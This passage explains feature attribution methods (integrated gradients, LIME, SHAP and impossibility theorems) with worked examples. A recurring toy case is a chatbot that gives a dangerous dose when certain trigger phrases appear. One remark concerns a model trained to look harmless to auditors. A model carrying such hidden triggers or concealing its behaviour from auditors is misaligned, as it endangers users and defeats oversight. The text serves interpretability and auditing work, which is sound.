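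The same applies to the chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose. Comparing the user's prompt with an empty one would assign importance to every word that made it a question about sleep, while comparing it with a copy that lacks only a suspicious phrase would isolate the effect of that phrase.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, and they used a black image for object recognition. This assumes that black means "nothing there". Since the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, black pixels always score zero, even when they are part of a killer whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues give the medical example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal but would get no importance with an all-zero baseline.

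Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids a fixed colour, but it tends to assign more importance to fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred.

An average input can serve as a baseline that represents a typical case, so a feature near its average scores close to zero. However, the average may be an input that never occurs. Expected gradients instead computes scores against many training examples and averages them. Suppose the training inputs for the ramp are 0 and 3. Their average is 1.5, and using it as the baseline gives an input of 2 a score of 0. Expected gradients gives the same input 0.5, the average of its scores against baseline 0, which is 1, and baseline 3, which is 0. Expected gradients needs more samples for its scores to stabilise, but it does not treat one colour or value as the absence of a feature.

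A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text. They acknowledged that a zero embedding matches no real word, but justified the choice by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives for a text classifier: the model's mask token, its padding token and the mean of all its embeddings.

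A mask token represents missing text only if the model has been trained to treat it that way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline for a model trained to fill in masked tokens. Most chatbots are instead trained to predict the next token and have no mask token. Padding tokens and zeros are unfamiliar inputs for these models, so their outputs on them may reveal little about how they handle real text.

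Sequential integrated gradients, a variant for text, masks one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. This keeps the comparison close to real text. But by completeness, the word's total score equals the change in output when the mask replaces the word, which can be computed with two ordinary runs of the model.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined the gradients along the path from zero embeddings to the actual input in a small Llama model. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, whatever the words were. They attribute this to "attention sinks", the tendency of language models to direct attention to the start of a text. These early-token gradients dominated the total, so integrated gradients could obscure relevant words. In a sentence where the model predicted "liberal" for someone connected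 with Columbia, the method obscured the word "Columbia", which the gradient at the actual input had picked out.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring tokens in six small models on two tasks and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell. When they used padding tokens as replacements, integrated gradients beat gradient times input in only one of twelve comparisons, and narrowly. It was far behind on the Llama models and about level on the others. When they used zeros, which match the baseline for integrated gradients, it did better in four of the twelve. They kept only the size of each token's scores, which discards the sign and completeness, so the experiment tests a simplified form of integrated gradients.

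### A comparison with known equations

It is rarely possible to check scores against the truth, because nobody knows what a large network should depend on. Higgs and colleagues used a system whose dynamics are known exactly, the equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state (x, y, z) loops around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Small disturbances usually have little effect within a lobe, but near the crossing between the lobes they can send the state to the other side. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

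The equations also give the true slopes, the rates at which each future value changes with each present one. The researchers used these slopes to build a reference for each of three families of methods, then compared seven methods with the references at 500 points. The reference for the plain gradient is the slope itself. For gradient times input and three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network, the reference is the slope times the current state. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, it is the slope averaged along a path from the mean state.

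Each family agreed best with its own reference. For the two families that measure contributions, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86–0.99 with the matching reference, excluding one version of relevance propagation, and at 0.19–0.33 with the other family's reference. Signs distinguished the families less clearly, agreeing 90–100% of the time with the matching reference and 65–76% with the other. The plain gradient and the second family had almost no correlation when signs were included. The high agreement with matching references is partly built in, since each reference uses the same formula as its family, with the true slopes in place of the network's. The low agreement between families is more informative, because it shows that two methods can both work as designed and still disagree about how much an input matters.

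The scores were furthest from the references inside the lobes, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network can get the slopes wrong and still predict well. For the plain gradient, the mismatch must come from the network, because the method computes the network's slopes exactly. Near the crossing, the forecasts were worse but the slopes were closer to the true ones, so judging by forecast accuracy alone would have misidentified where the network had learned the dynamics best.

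## Shapley values and local linear models

Occlusion removes one feature and measures how far the output falls, so it requires only running the network, whereas gradient methods require access to its internals.

Occlusion misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose only if the prompt contains a question about sleeping pills (A) and at least one of two trigger phrases (B and C). The output is 1 if the answer is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. When the prompt contains all three parts, deleting A lowers the output from 1 to 0, so A scores 1. Deleting only B or only C leaves the other phrase to trigger the dangerous answer, so both phrases score 0. An investigator who trusted these scores would conclude that neither phrase matters, although deleting both makes the answer safe.

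Adding parts one at a time to an empty prompt doesn't help, because no part produces the dangerous answer by itself. The investigator has to remove features together to detect the backup.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the results of many such removals. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that can be on or off. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, uses an image of 256 by 256 pixels cut into quarters, where switching a quarter off turns it black. The list (0, 1, 1, 0) then stands for a copy of the image that keeps only the top right and bottom left quarters.
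2. Make many copies of the input with different parts switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the on/off values to the outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most. The coefficients are the scores.

If zᵢ is 1 when part i is on and 0 when it is off, the fit chooses the numbers w₀, w₁, …, wₙ that minimise

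sum over copies of: weight × (output − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − wₙzₙ)²

The chatbot's prompt has three parts and therefore eight possible copies. If each missing part halves a copy's weight, the best fit is

−0.30 + 0.89·z_A + 0.22·z_B + 0.22·z_C

Both trigger phrases now have positive scores, but the size of those scores depends on the weighting. If each missing part cuts the weight to a tenth, the scores become 0.99, 0.08 and 0.08, which is close to what occlusion gives. The scores of 0.89, 0.22 and 0.22 also lack completeness, since they add up to 1.33, while the output rises by only 1 between the empty prompt and the full one.

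### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants, called players. A value function v gives the amount v(S) that any group S of players, called a coalition, could earn without the others. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition is the increase in its value when i joins. A player's Shapley value is their marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the players could join one by one.

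For the chatbot, the players are the parts of the prompt and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, so the usual formula groups them by coalition. With n players, the score of player i is

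φᵢ = sum over all S without i of: [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Phrase B adds something only when A is the only player before it, which happens in 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 of the orders.

Integrated gradients, known in economics as the Aumann–Shapley value, is a continuous counterpart of the Shapley value, and the two can give different attributions. For x₁²x₂ at (2, 2) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes more of the output to x₁. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because changing either feature alone from its baseline leaves the output at zero.

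### Which axioms single it out

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the coalition versions of four axioms used for integrated gradients: completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to v(all players) − v(no players), and dummy means that a player who never changes a coalition's value scores 0.

Lundberg and Lee, who brought the Shapley value into wide use in machine learning in 2017, relied on a different list of properties that goes back to the economist H. Peyton Young. It replaces linearity with consistency, which requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its score must be at least as large too. Van Batenburg proves that the symmetry property is still needed, although Lundberg and Lee claimed that consistency makes it unnecessary. For example, if we always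 use one order, such as A, B, C, instead of averaging over all of them, the scores are complete and consistent, but B gets 1 and C gets 0 even though the two phrases are interchangeable.

These theorems determine how to divide credit once someone has chosen a value function, which assigns a worth to each coalition. Most disputes about Shapley values in machine learning concern the choice of value function.

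### The cost of exact scores

With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so three features need 8 values and thirty need more than a billion. Exact computation is feasible only for small inputs or certain kinds of model. A common approximation is to average each feature's marginal contribution over random orders of the features.

Another approximation turns the problem into a LIME-style fit. Mathematicians had known since 1988 that a particular weighting makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee used this result in a method called KernelSHAP. A copy with s of its n parts switched on gets a weight proportional to

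1 / [ (number of ways to choose s parts from n) × s × (n − s) ]

The weight is infinite for the empty copy and the full copy, so the fit has to match both exactly. For the chatbot's prompt, the other six copies have the same weight, and the fit returns 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In larger problems, KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of the copies. FastSHAP, a later method, trains a second network to output the scores directly, which moves most of the computation to training.

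### SHAP and its value function

Deleting a sentence from a prompt leaves a valid prompt, but a model that reads a table with twenty columns can't run on twelve. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the method of Lundberg and Lee, handles this by averaging over the missing features:

v(S) = expected output when the features in S keep their present values

The scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output. The average over missing features can be conditional or interventional. A conditional expectation averages only over inputs that are plausible given the fixed features. An interventional (or marginal) expectation draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores any correlation with the fixed ones. If the features are independent, the two are equal.

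They can differ a lot when features are correlated. For the identical coin flips from the discussion of zeros and a model that outputs x₁, the values at the input (1, 1) are as follows.

| Expectation | Nothing fixed | x₁ fixed | x₂ fixed | Both fixed | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

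The conditional version gives half the credit to x₂, which the model never uses. If x₂ matched x₁ only 90% of the time, x₂ would still score 0.2 and x₁ would score 0.3. Merrick and Taly warn in *The Explanation Game* that SHAP's formulation may give substantial credit to features that play no role in the model.

The interventional version avoids this problem, but it has to run the model on impossible inputs such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, as shuffling a column does. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prefer the conditional version because they think the alternative overemphasises the model's algebra and neglects the statistical structure of the data. The algebra matters to an auditor checking whether a deployed model uses a sensitive attribute, so the interventional version is better for that purpose. The conditional version is more informative about what a feature reveals but, like conditional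 permutation, it needs a good model of the correlations between features.

Readers cannot tell from the name "SHAP" alone which version a paper used. According to Enouen and Liu, the original SHAP paper treated the interventional expectation as a simplification of the conditional one, whereas *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives SHAP values as an example of the interventional kind.

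For text, the method also has to replace missing words. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) tested a sentiment classifier that labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. "Confusing" and "fun" ranked as the most influential words whether the replacements were random or conditional (chosen to suit the remaining words). The ranks of "plot" and "but" were often misleading with random replacements and could also be wrong with conditional ones.

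### A tree with a puzzling zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that SHAP's value function can mislead even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. One example is a regression tree (a model that reaches its output through a series of yes/no tests) with two features, each 0 or 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
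|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). As long as x₁ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. Changing x₁ alone raises the output to 3/2, and changing x₂ alone does nothing. With all four inputs equally likely, the coalition values are:

| Features fixed | Outputs averaged | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
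| x₁ = 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders, so the scores are

x₁: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

x₂: ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4 + 0 = 0.25

x₁ scores 0 even though changing it alone can change this output, while x₂, which cannot change the output by itself, receives the entire attribution. Conditional and interventional expectations give the same scores here because the features are independent. With (0, 0) as a fixed baseline, x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 1, so x₂ still scores higher.

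Létoffé and colleagues give a second example with three features and possible outputs 0, 1, 4 and 7. Again, fixing the first feature guarantees the output, yet its SHAP score is 0, while the other two features score 0.083 and −0.5. They also construct a continuous model in which x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1/2, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

### The case against the expected value

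The tree first appeared in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), in which the same three researchers argue that the Shapley formula is sound and the fault lies in the value function. An expected value depends on outputs far from the one under investigation. In the tree, let a and b be the outputs for x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Working through the same calculation gives

score of x₁ = (4 − a − 3b) / 8

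score of x₂ = (b − a) / 8

With a = −1/2 and b = 3/2, these are 0 and 1/4. The score of x₁ is zero only because of the values in another part of the tree. Raising b to 2 changes it to −3/16, and lowering b to 1/2 changes it to 3/8. Neither change affects the output at (1, 1), and fixing x₁ is still enough to guarantee that output.

Their replacement value function uses a logical test instead of an average: v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. S is sufficient if v(S) = 1. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any member is removed. For the tree, {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} are sufficient and the other two sets are not, so the corrected Shapley scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For the chatbot's prompt, the scores are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

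The corrected scores are zero for the irrelevant features and no others. They do not depend on the numerical size of the other outputs, and they work for categories such as "cat" and "dog" that have no average. But they ignore how much an output changes, so a change from 1 to 1.01 counts as much as one from 1 to 100. When outputs are continuous, the investigator can set a tolerance below which a change doesn't count, but the scores may depend heavily on that tolerance. If changes of up to 0.5 did not count in the tree, fixing either feature would be enough and both would score 1/2.

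The yes/no test also treats all insufficient sets alike. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes a variant that gives partial credit. In the paper's example, fixing any two of three features guarantees the output, so the yes/no test gives each feature 1/3. There are seven ways to change the output by altering just two features. One alters features 1 and 2, four alter 1 and 3, and two alter 2 and 3. The variant divides the credit for blocking each change equally between its two features, which gives features 1, 2 and 3 shares of 36%, 21% and 43%.

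### What the corrected scores cost

A few random inputs are enough to estimate an average, but proving that a set of features is sufficient requires ruling out every input that keeps those features' values and changes the output. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that by 2022, researchers could do the related task of finding one minimal sufficient set in polynomial time for decision trees and efficiently in practice for random forests, but it remained hard in practice for neural networks.

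The corrected scores are also defined over exponentially many coalitions, and Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for computing them exactly. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling random feature orders. For complex models, it also tests whether a set of features is sufficient using only a sample of inputs, and the set passes if the sample contains no counterexample. This makes the tool practical, but a counterexample may exist outside the sample, so the tool loses the guarantee that motivated the logical definition.

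A comparison of nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets used 50 test inputs for each tabular dataset and 20 for images of handwritten digits. nuSHAP was faster on six datasets and slower on five. On the digits, it took an average of 49 seconds per computation, compared with 281 for SHAP.

They also measured how far the two tools agreed on the most important features, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top three. Average agreement ranged from 0 on the digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of irises. The researchers conclude that the tools are essentially uncorrelated, but this is too strong for the two decision-tree models, where agreement averaged about 0.7 and 0.84. Low agreement elsewhere shows that the choice of value function matters on ordinary data as well as constructed examples. The comparison cannot establish that SHAP is wrong, because it has no independent record of which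 features mattered.

### What SHAP scores do explain

The best defence of SHAP is that its scores explain how the output differs from the average, not which feature could change the output from its current value. The tree's average output is 3/4 and its output at (1, 1) is 1, so the scores must add up to 1/4. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if x₂ is unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if x₂ = 1 is already known. These effects cancel, so x₁ scores 0. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output by 1/2 if x₁ is unknown and leaves it unchanged if x₁ = 1 is already known, so x₂ scores the average, 1/4.

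Enouen and Liu make nearly this defence. They argue that SHAP scores measure contribution, which they call height, and should not be tested as if they measured sensitivity. A feature's score can be zero at one input but not at another, so they judge whether the feature matters in general by whether its score varies across inputs. In the tree, the score of x₁ is 0 at (1, 1) and at (0, 1), but 1/2 at (1, 0) and −1/2 at (0, 0).

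Christoph Molnar, who writes about interpretable machine learning, offers a broader and more practical defence in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* In his experience, SHAP, permutation importance and plots of feature effects usually give a coherent picture when applied to the same model, though he calls his examples anecdotal.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), the critics anticipate the reply that SHAP scores have some other meaning, and say they would be mystified if any such meaning kept the scores from misleading people. They point out that earlier work had claimed much more for the scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. In the tree, x₂ cannot change this output, yet it scores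 0.25. It does influence the expected output, and the dummy axiom covers only that kind of influence. The mathematics is therefore consistent, but a reader who takes "influence" in its everyday sense would expect something the axiom doesn't guarantee. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already objected that the game behind the scores does not match the uses people propose for them.

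SHAP is suitable for explaining why a model rated one prompt as riskier than the average prompt. It is the wrong tool for finding which phrase must remain in a prompt for the model to keep giving a dangerous answer, and a SHAP score of 0 is not enough to rule a phrase out.

Enouen and Liu trace SHAP's failures to interactions, meaning effects that depend on several features together. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved. In the tree, x₁ alone has an effect of +1/4, x₂ alone has an effect of +1/2, and their interaction is −1/2. Each feature receives half of the interaction, so x₁ gets a score of 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which shows neither its own effect nor its share of the interaction.

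Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP scores can distinguish between all the models in a given class only if those models have no interactions. A practical check is to fit an additive model, which is a sum of separate functions of each feature, and see whether it predicts as well as the original. The tree fails this check because its best additive fit is off by 1/2 at every input. On many tabular datasets, additive models with few or no interaction terms perform about as well as more complex ones. Enouen and Liu say the gap is very large in image and language tasks, and they demonstrate it on a bird classification task.

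## What complete and linear scores cannot tell you

Integrated gradients and SHAP both produce scores that add up exactly and treat sums of functions consistently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version January 2024) proved that these properties stop the scores from answering some ordinary questions about a model. Many researchers count the properties in the methods' favour. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the theory, still calls the axioms behind the Shapley value a strong justification for its faithfulness.

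### A question about nearby inputs

The theorem concerns using the scores for one input to infer how the model behaves near that input. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would improve her credit rating, a question researchers call algorithmic recourse. An auditor may ask whether small changes to a spurious feature, such as the background of a medical scan, alter the diagnosis.

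Bilodeau and colleagues treat such a question as a hypothesis test. For the applicant, the null hypothesis could be that the rating rises with a small increase in income, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule for choosing between the two from the importance scores, possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the probability that it returns "falls" when the rating does fall, for whichever model makes this probability lowest. Its specificity is the probability that it returns "rises" when the rating does rise, again for whichever model makes this probability lowest.

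Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Any other guessing rate also gives two numbers that sum to 1. The theorem states that for every test based on a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the scores has a better worst case than guessing.

The proof needs four premises. The first is completeness, measured against one baseline or against the average output over several. The second is linearity, which requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because it satisfies the linearity and dummy axioms, but conditional SHAP can violate it when features are correlated. The third premise is that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood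 that the question is about. The fourth is that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined end to end. ReLU networks compute functions of this kind.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose the rating depends only on income, scaled so that the baseline is x = 0 and the applicant is at x = 1. One model outputs x. The other model's output rises with slope 4 until x = 0.5, then falls with slope −2.

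| Income x | Steady model | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. Integrated gradients computes this score by averaging the slopes, which are 4 and −2 in one model, while SHAP subtracts the baseline output directly. But increasing income by 0.1 raises one model's rating by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.2.

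Any test receives the same score in both cases, so it must output "falls" with the same probability p. It is therefore right with probability p if the real model is the peaked one, and 1 − p if it is the steady one. Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case rates, so they are at most p and 1 − p respectively. Telling the applicant her rating and the baseline rating wouldn't help, because those are also the same under both models.

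Complete and linear scores also cannot tell an auditor how small changes to an input would affect the output. If a model's output rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays flat, the input's score at x = 1 is 1, although small changes there do not affect the output. If the output instead falls back to 0 at x = 1, the score is 0, although the output is falling steeply there.

These constructions work because the model can behave in any way between the baseline and the neighbourhood. They also work when only part of a baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood. For example, if 10% of the baseline inputs are outside it, raising the model's output on them by 10 raises the average baseline output by 1 and lowers the total score by 1, without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant.

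### From one feature to many

With several features, completeness alone would allow the scores to carry information about the local slope. A method could add the slope of the first feature to that feature's score and subtract it from the second feature's score without changing the total.

Completeness alone fixes only the sum of the scores, but adding linearity fixes each feature's score when the model is a sum of single-feature functions. Suppose a model with twenty features outputs g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₂₀(x₂₀). Linearity gives feature 1 the score that g₁ would get by itself, and completeness sets that score to the change in g₁ from the baseline. Replacing a steady g₁ with a peaked one that has the same change from the baseline therefore leaves all twenty scores unchanged. Making the same choice for every feature gives 2²⁰ models, more than a million, with identical scores and every possible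 combination of rising and falling outputs.

Models with interactions don't rescue the test. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over the whole class, and the additive models are already in it.

### Models drawn at random

Scores may usually be right even if a theorem proves that they can fail in the worst case. A small calculation shows how often the sign of a score can mislead when the model is drawn at random.

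Suppose a one-feature model consists of two straight pieces of equal length between the baseline and the input, with slopes drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0. The score has the sign of the sum of the slopes, while the model's behaviour near the input depends only on the second slope. The two signs differ when the first slope is steeper and has the opposite sign, which happens with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. If the first piece is three times as long as the second, they differ about 40% of the time. The further the baseline is from the input, the more of the score comes from parts of the model that don't affect its behaviour near the input.

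Training doesn't draw networks at random, so these error rates needn't hold for a trained network.

### Running the model on the question itself

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that bear on it. If the applicant cares about an increase to exactly x = 1.1, one run at that input distinguishes the steady model from the peaked one.

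Broader questions take more queries to answer. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether any combination of small changes would raise her rating above a threshold, and the combinations that would do so span half the permitted range of each feature. With one feature, a random query finds such a combination half the time, so five queries give her a better than 95% chance of finding one. With ten features, only one query in 1,024 succeeds on average, and she needs about 3,100 for a 95% chance. With twenty, she needs about three million. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

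The number of queries also grows when the successful combinations span less of each range. If they span a quarter instead of half, ten features already require about three million queries.

Still, 3,100 runs for ten features is a small number by the standards of importance scores. Exact SHAP scores for ten features need the value of 1,024 coalitions, and averaging each one over 100 background inputs takes about 100,000 runs. But repeated querying requires an investigator to choose which feature to vary. One who doesn't yet know may still want scores as a first guide, and can then check the guess directly.

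### Where the theorem stops

In a linear model, the score divided by the distance from the baseline is the slope, so a score of 1 at a distance of 1 means that the output rises by 1 per unit everywhere. The theorem doesn't apply if we know that the model is linear, because that rules out the peaked alternative.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients either, since they are not complete. At x = 1 the gradients of the two models are 1 and −2, which correctly give each model's response to a sufficiently small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients work for infinitesimal changes. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, because its coefficients need not add up to any particular total, but this doesn't guarantee that LIME succeeds.

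Some uses of scores don't depend on how the model behaves on nearby inputs. If an analyst only wants to divide the gap between this output and the baseline output among the parts of the input, complete scores do that. Another example is deleting a phrase from a chatbot's prompt, where the baseline is the prompt without the phrase. If that phrase is the only part under study, its score is exactly the effect of deleting it. With several phrases, the scores can still mislead because they split the effects of interactions among the phrases.

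*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, by Christoph Molnar, is relevant to the worst-case reading, though it doesn't discuss this theorem. Molnar argues that we shouldn't abandon a method just because it can do harm in one scenario, and should instead ask whether it does more good than harm overall. He concedes that this is hard to test, because it would require a representative sample of real applications and a measure of success. His argument is reasonable for exploratory work but weaker for safety, where we care about the worst case and someone may have trained the model to look harmless.

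### How simple the model has to be

The premise about rich model classes has since received the most attention. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a much weaker requirement than correctly answering a particular question. A user starts with a class of models, any of which could be the real one. Learning the output at one input rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it excludes a pattern of outputs that the output alone left possible. An explanation that fails this test adds no certain knowledge about the model's outputs on any finite set of other inputs.

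A user can't determine from the gradient whether a step of a given size will raise the output if the model can be any differentiable function. Limiting the steepness of the slope doesn't fix this, because the model can still change direction in a tiny region around the input without changing its outputs on the sample. The gradient becomes informative about small steps once there is also a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope at x is 2 and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Then a step of size h raises the output by at least 2h − 5h², so every step shorter than 0.4 is certain to raise it. Bilodeau and colleagues' result on infinitesimal changes is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because without a limit on curvature, a user doesn't know how small a change has to be.

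SHAP fails on decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can have leaves so small that it produces any outputs on a finite sample without changing these quantities. SHAP passes when the depth is limited. A tree of depth 3, for example, has at most eight distinct outputs, so once it fits a few inputs, its other outputs can no longer vary freely.

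More surprisingly, SHAP also fails on sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. Molnar offers additive models as evidence that SHAP reflects what a model does, and he is right that plotting each feature's scores against its values reproduces the shape of that feature's function. But each score gives only one point on that curve. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP still fails with any finite number of explanations, because the function could spike between the plotted points.

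Their standard counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. A smooth curve through a thousand points makes a hidden spike less plausible but doesn't rule it out, and they leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. Their proofs cover only tabular data. They also accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data and debugging code.

When the stakes are higher, they propose giving people information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. Sarpong and Commey similarly want every heatmap or ranking to come with the assumptions behind it. The steady and peaked models show why both kinds of information are needed. The method can have the same settings for both models, so readers could not tell the models apart from a report of those settings alone, but they could if the report also gave a limit on curvature.

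### Scores from many inputs

The impossibility theorem concerns the scores at one input, but analysts often average the absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and discard features with a low average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that discarding a feature can be a mistake even when it scores exactly 0 on every input that can occur. The paper's example uses data on a ring, but a smaller example shows the same problem. In it, only the first three inputs below occur, each a third of the time, and the scores come from the interventional version of SHAP.

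| x₁ | x₂ | Occurs in the data | Output | SHAP score of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 2 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1 | no | −3 | −5/3 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 0 | −1/3 |

The first two inputs differ only in x₁ and have different outputs, so the model uses x₁. But x₁ scores 0 on all the real data because interventional SHAP also runs the model on impossible combinations of values, and the outputs for those combinations cancel the effect of x₁. By completeness, x₂ gets all the credit, even for the difference in output between the first two inputs, which have the same value of x₂.

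The problem appears in the last three rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider every combination of values that the features can take separately, including values that never occur together. They prove that if a feature scores 0 on all these combinations, the model does not depend on that feature anywhere in this larger set. Another theorem covers average scores that are small but not zero. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently before computing the scores. The guarantee then holds even for KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the exact values.

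This positive result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. The peaked model scores 0 only where its output equals the baseline output, so scores across all incomes would show that it depends on income. But such scores show only whether the model uses a feature, and the applicant wanted to know which way her own rating would move.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but concerns a different problem, how to rank correlated features across several equally good models. If one model relies on x₁ and another on its near-copy x₂, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't be stable. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means in that paper that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean. The paper proposes averaging scores over an ensemble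 of models, which suits a scientist studying the data better than an investigator who has to explain one deployed chatbot.

### Changing what the scores are

Completeness seems the obvious premise to give up. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue for this in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, and their alternative to the axioms keeps only linearity. They show that requiring completeness for every baseline at once leads to a contradiction. They also observe that completeness and dummy fix the scores of any one-feature model, which is the same fact the impossibility proof relies on.

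A score that gives up completeness can still fail to distinguish the steady model from the peaked one. One of their replacement scores is the model's average output when a feature stays fixed and the others vary. With a single feature there is nothing to average, so the score is f(x), which is again 1 for both models. To tell them apart, a score has to depend on the model's behaviour near the input, as a gradient does.

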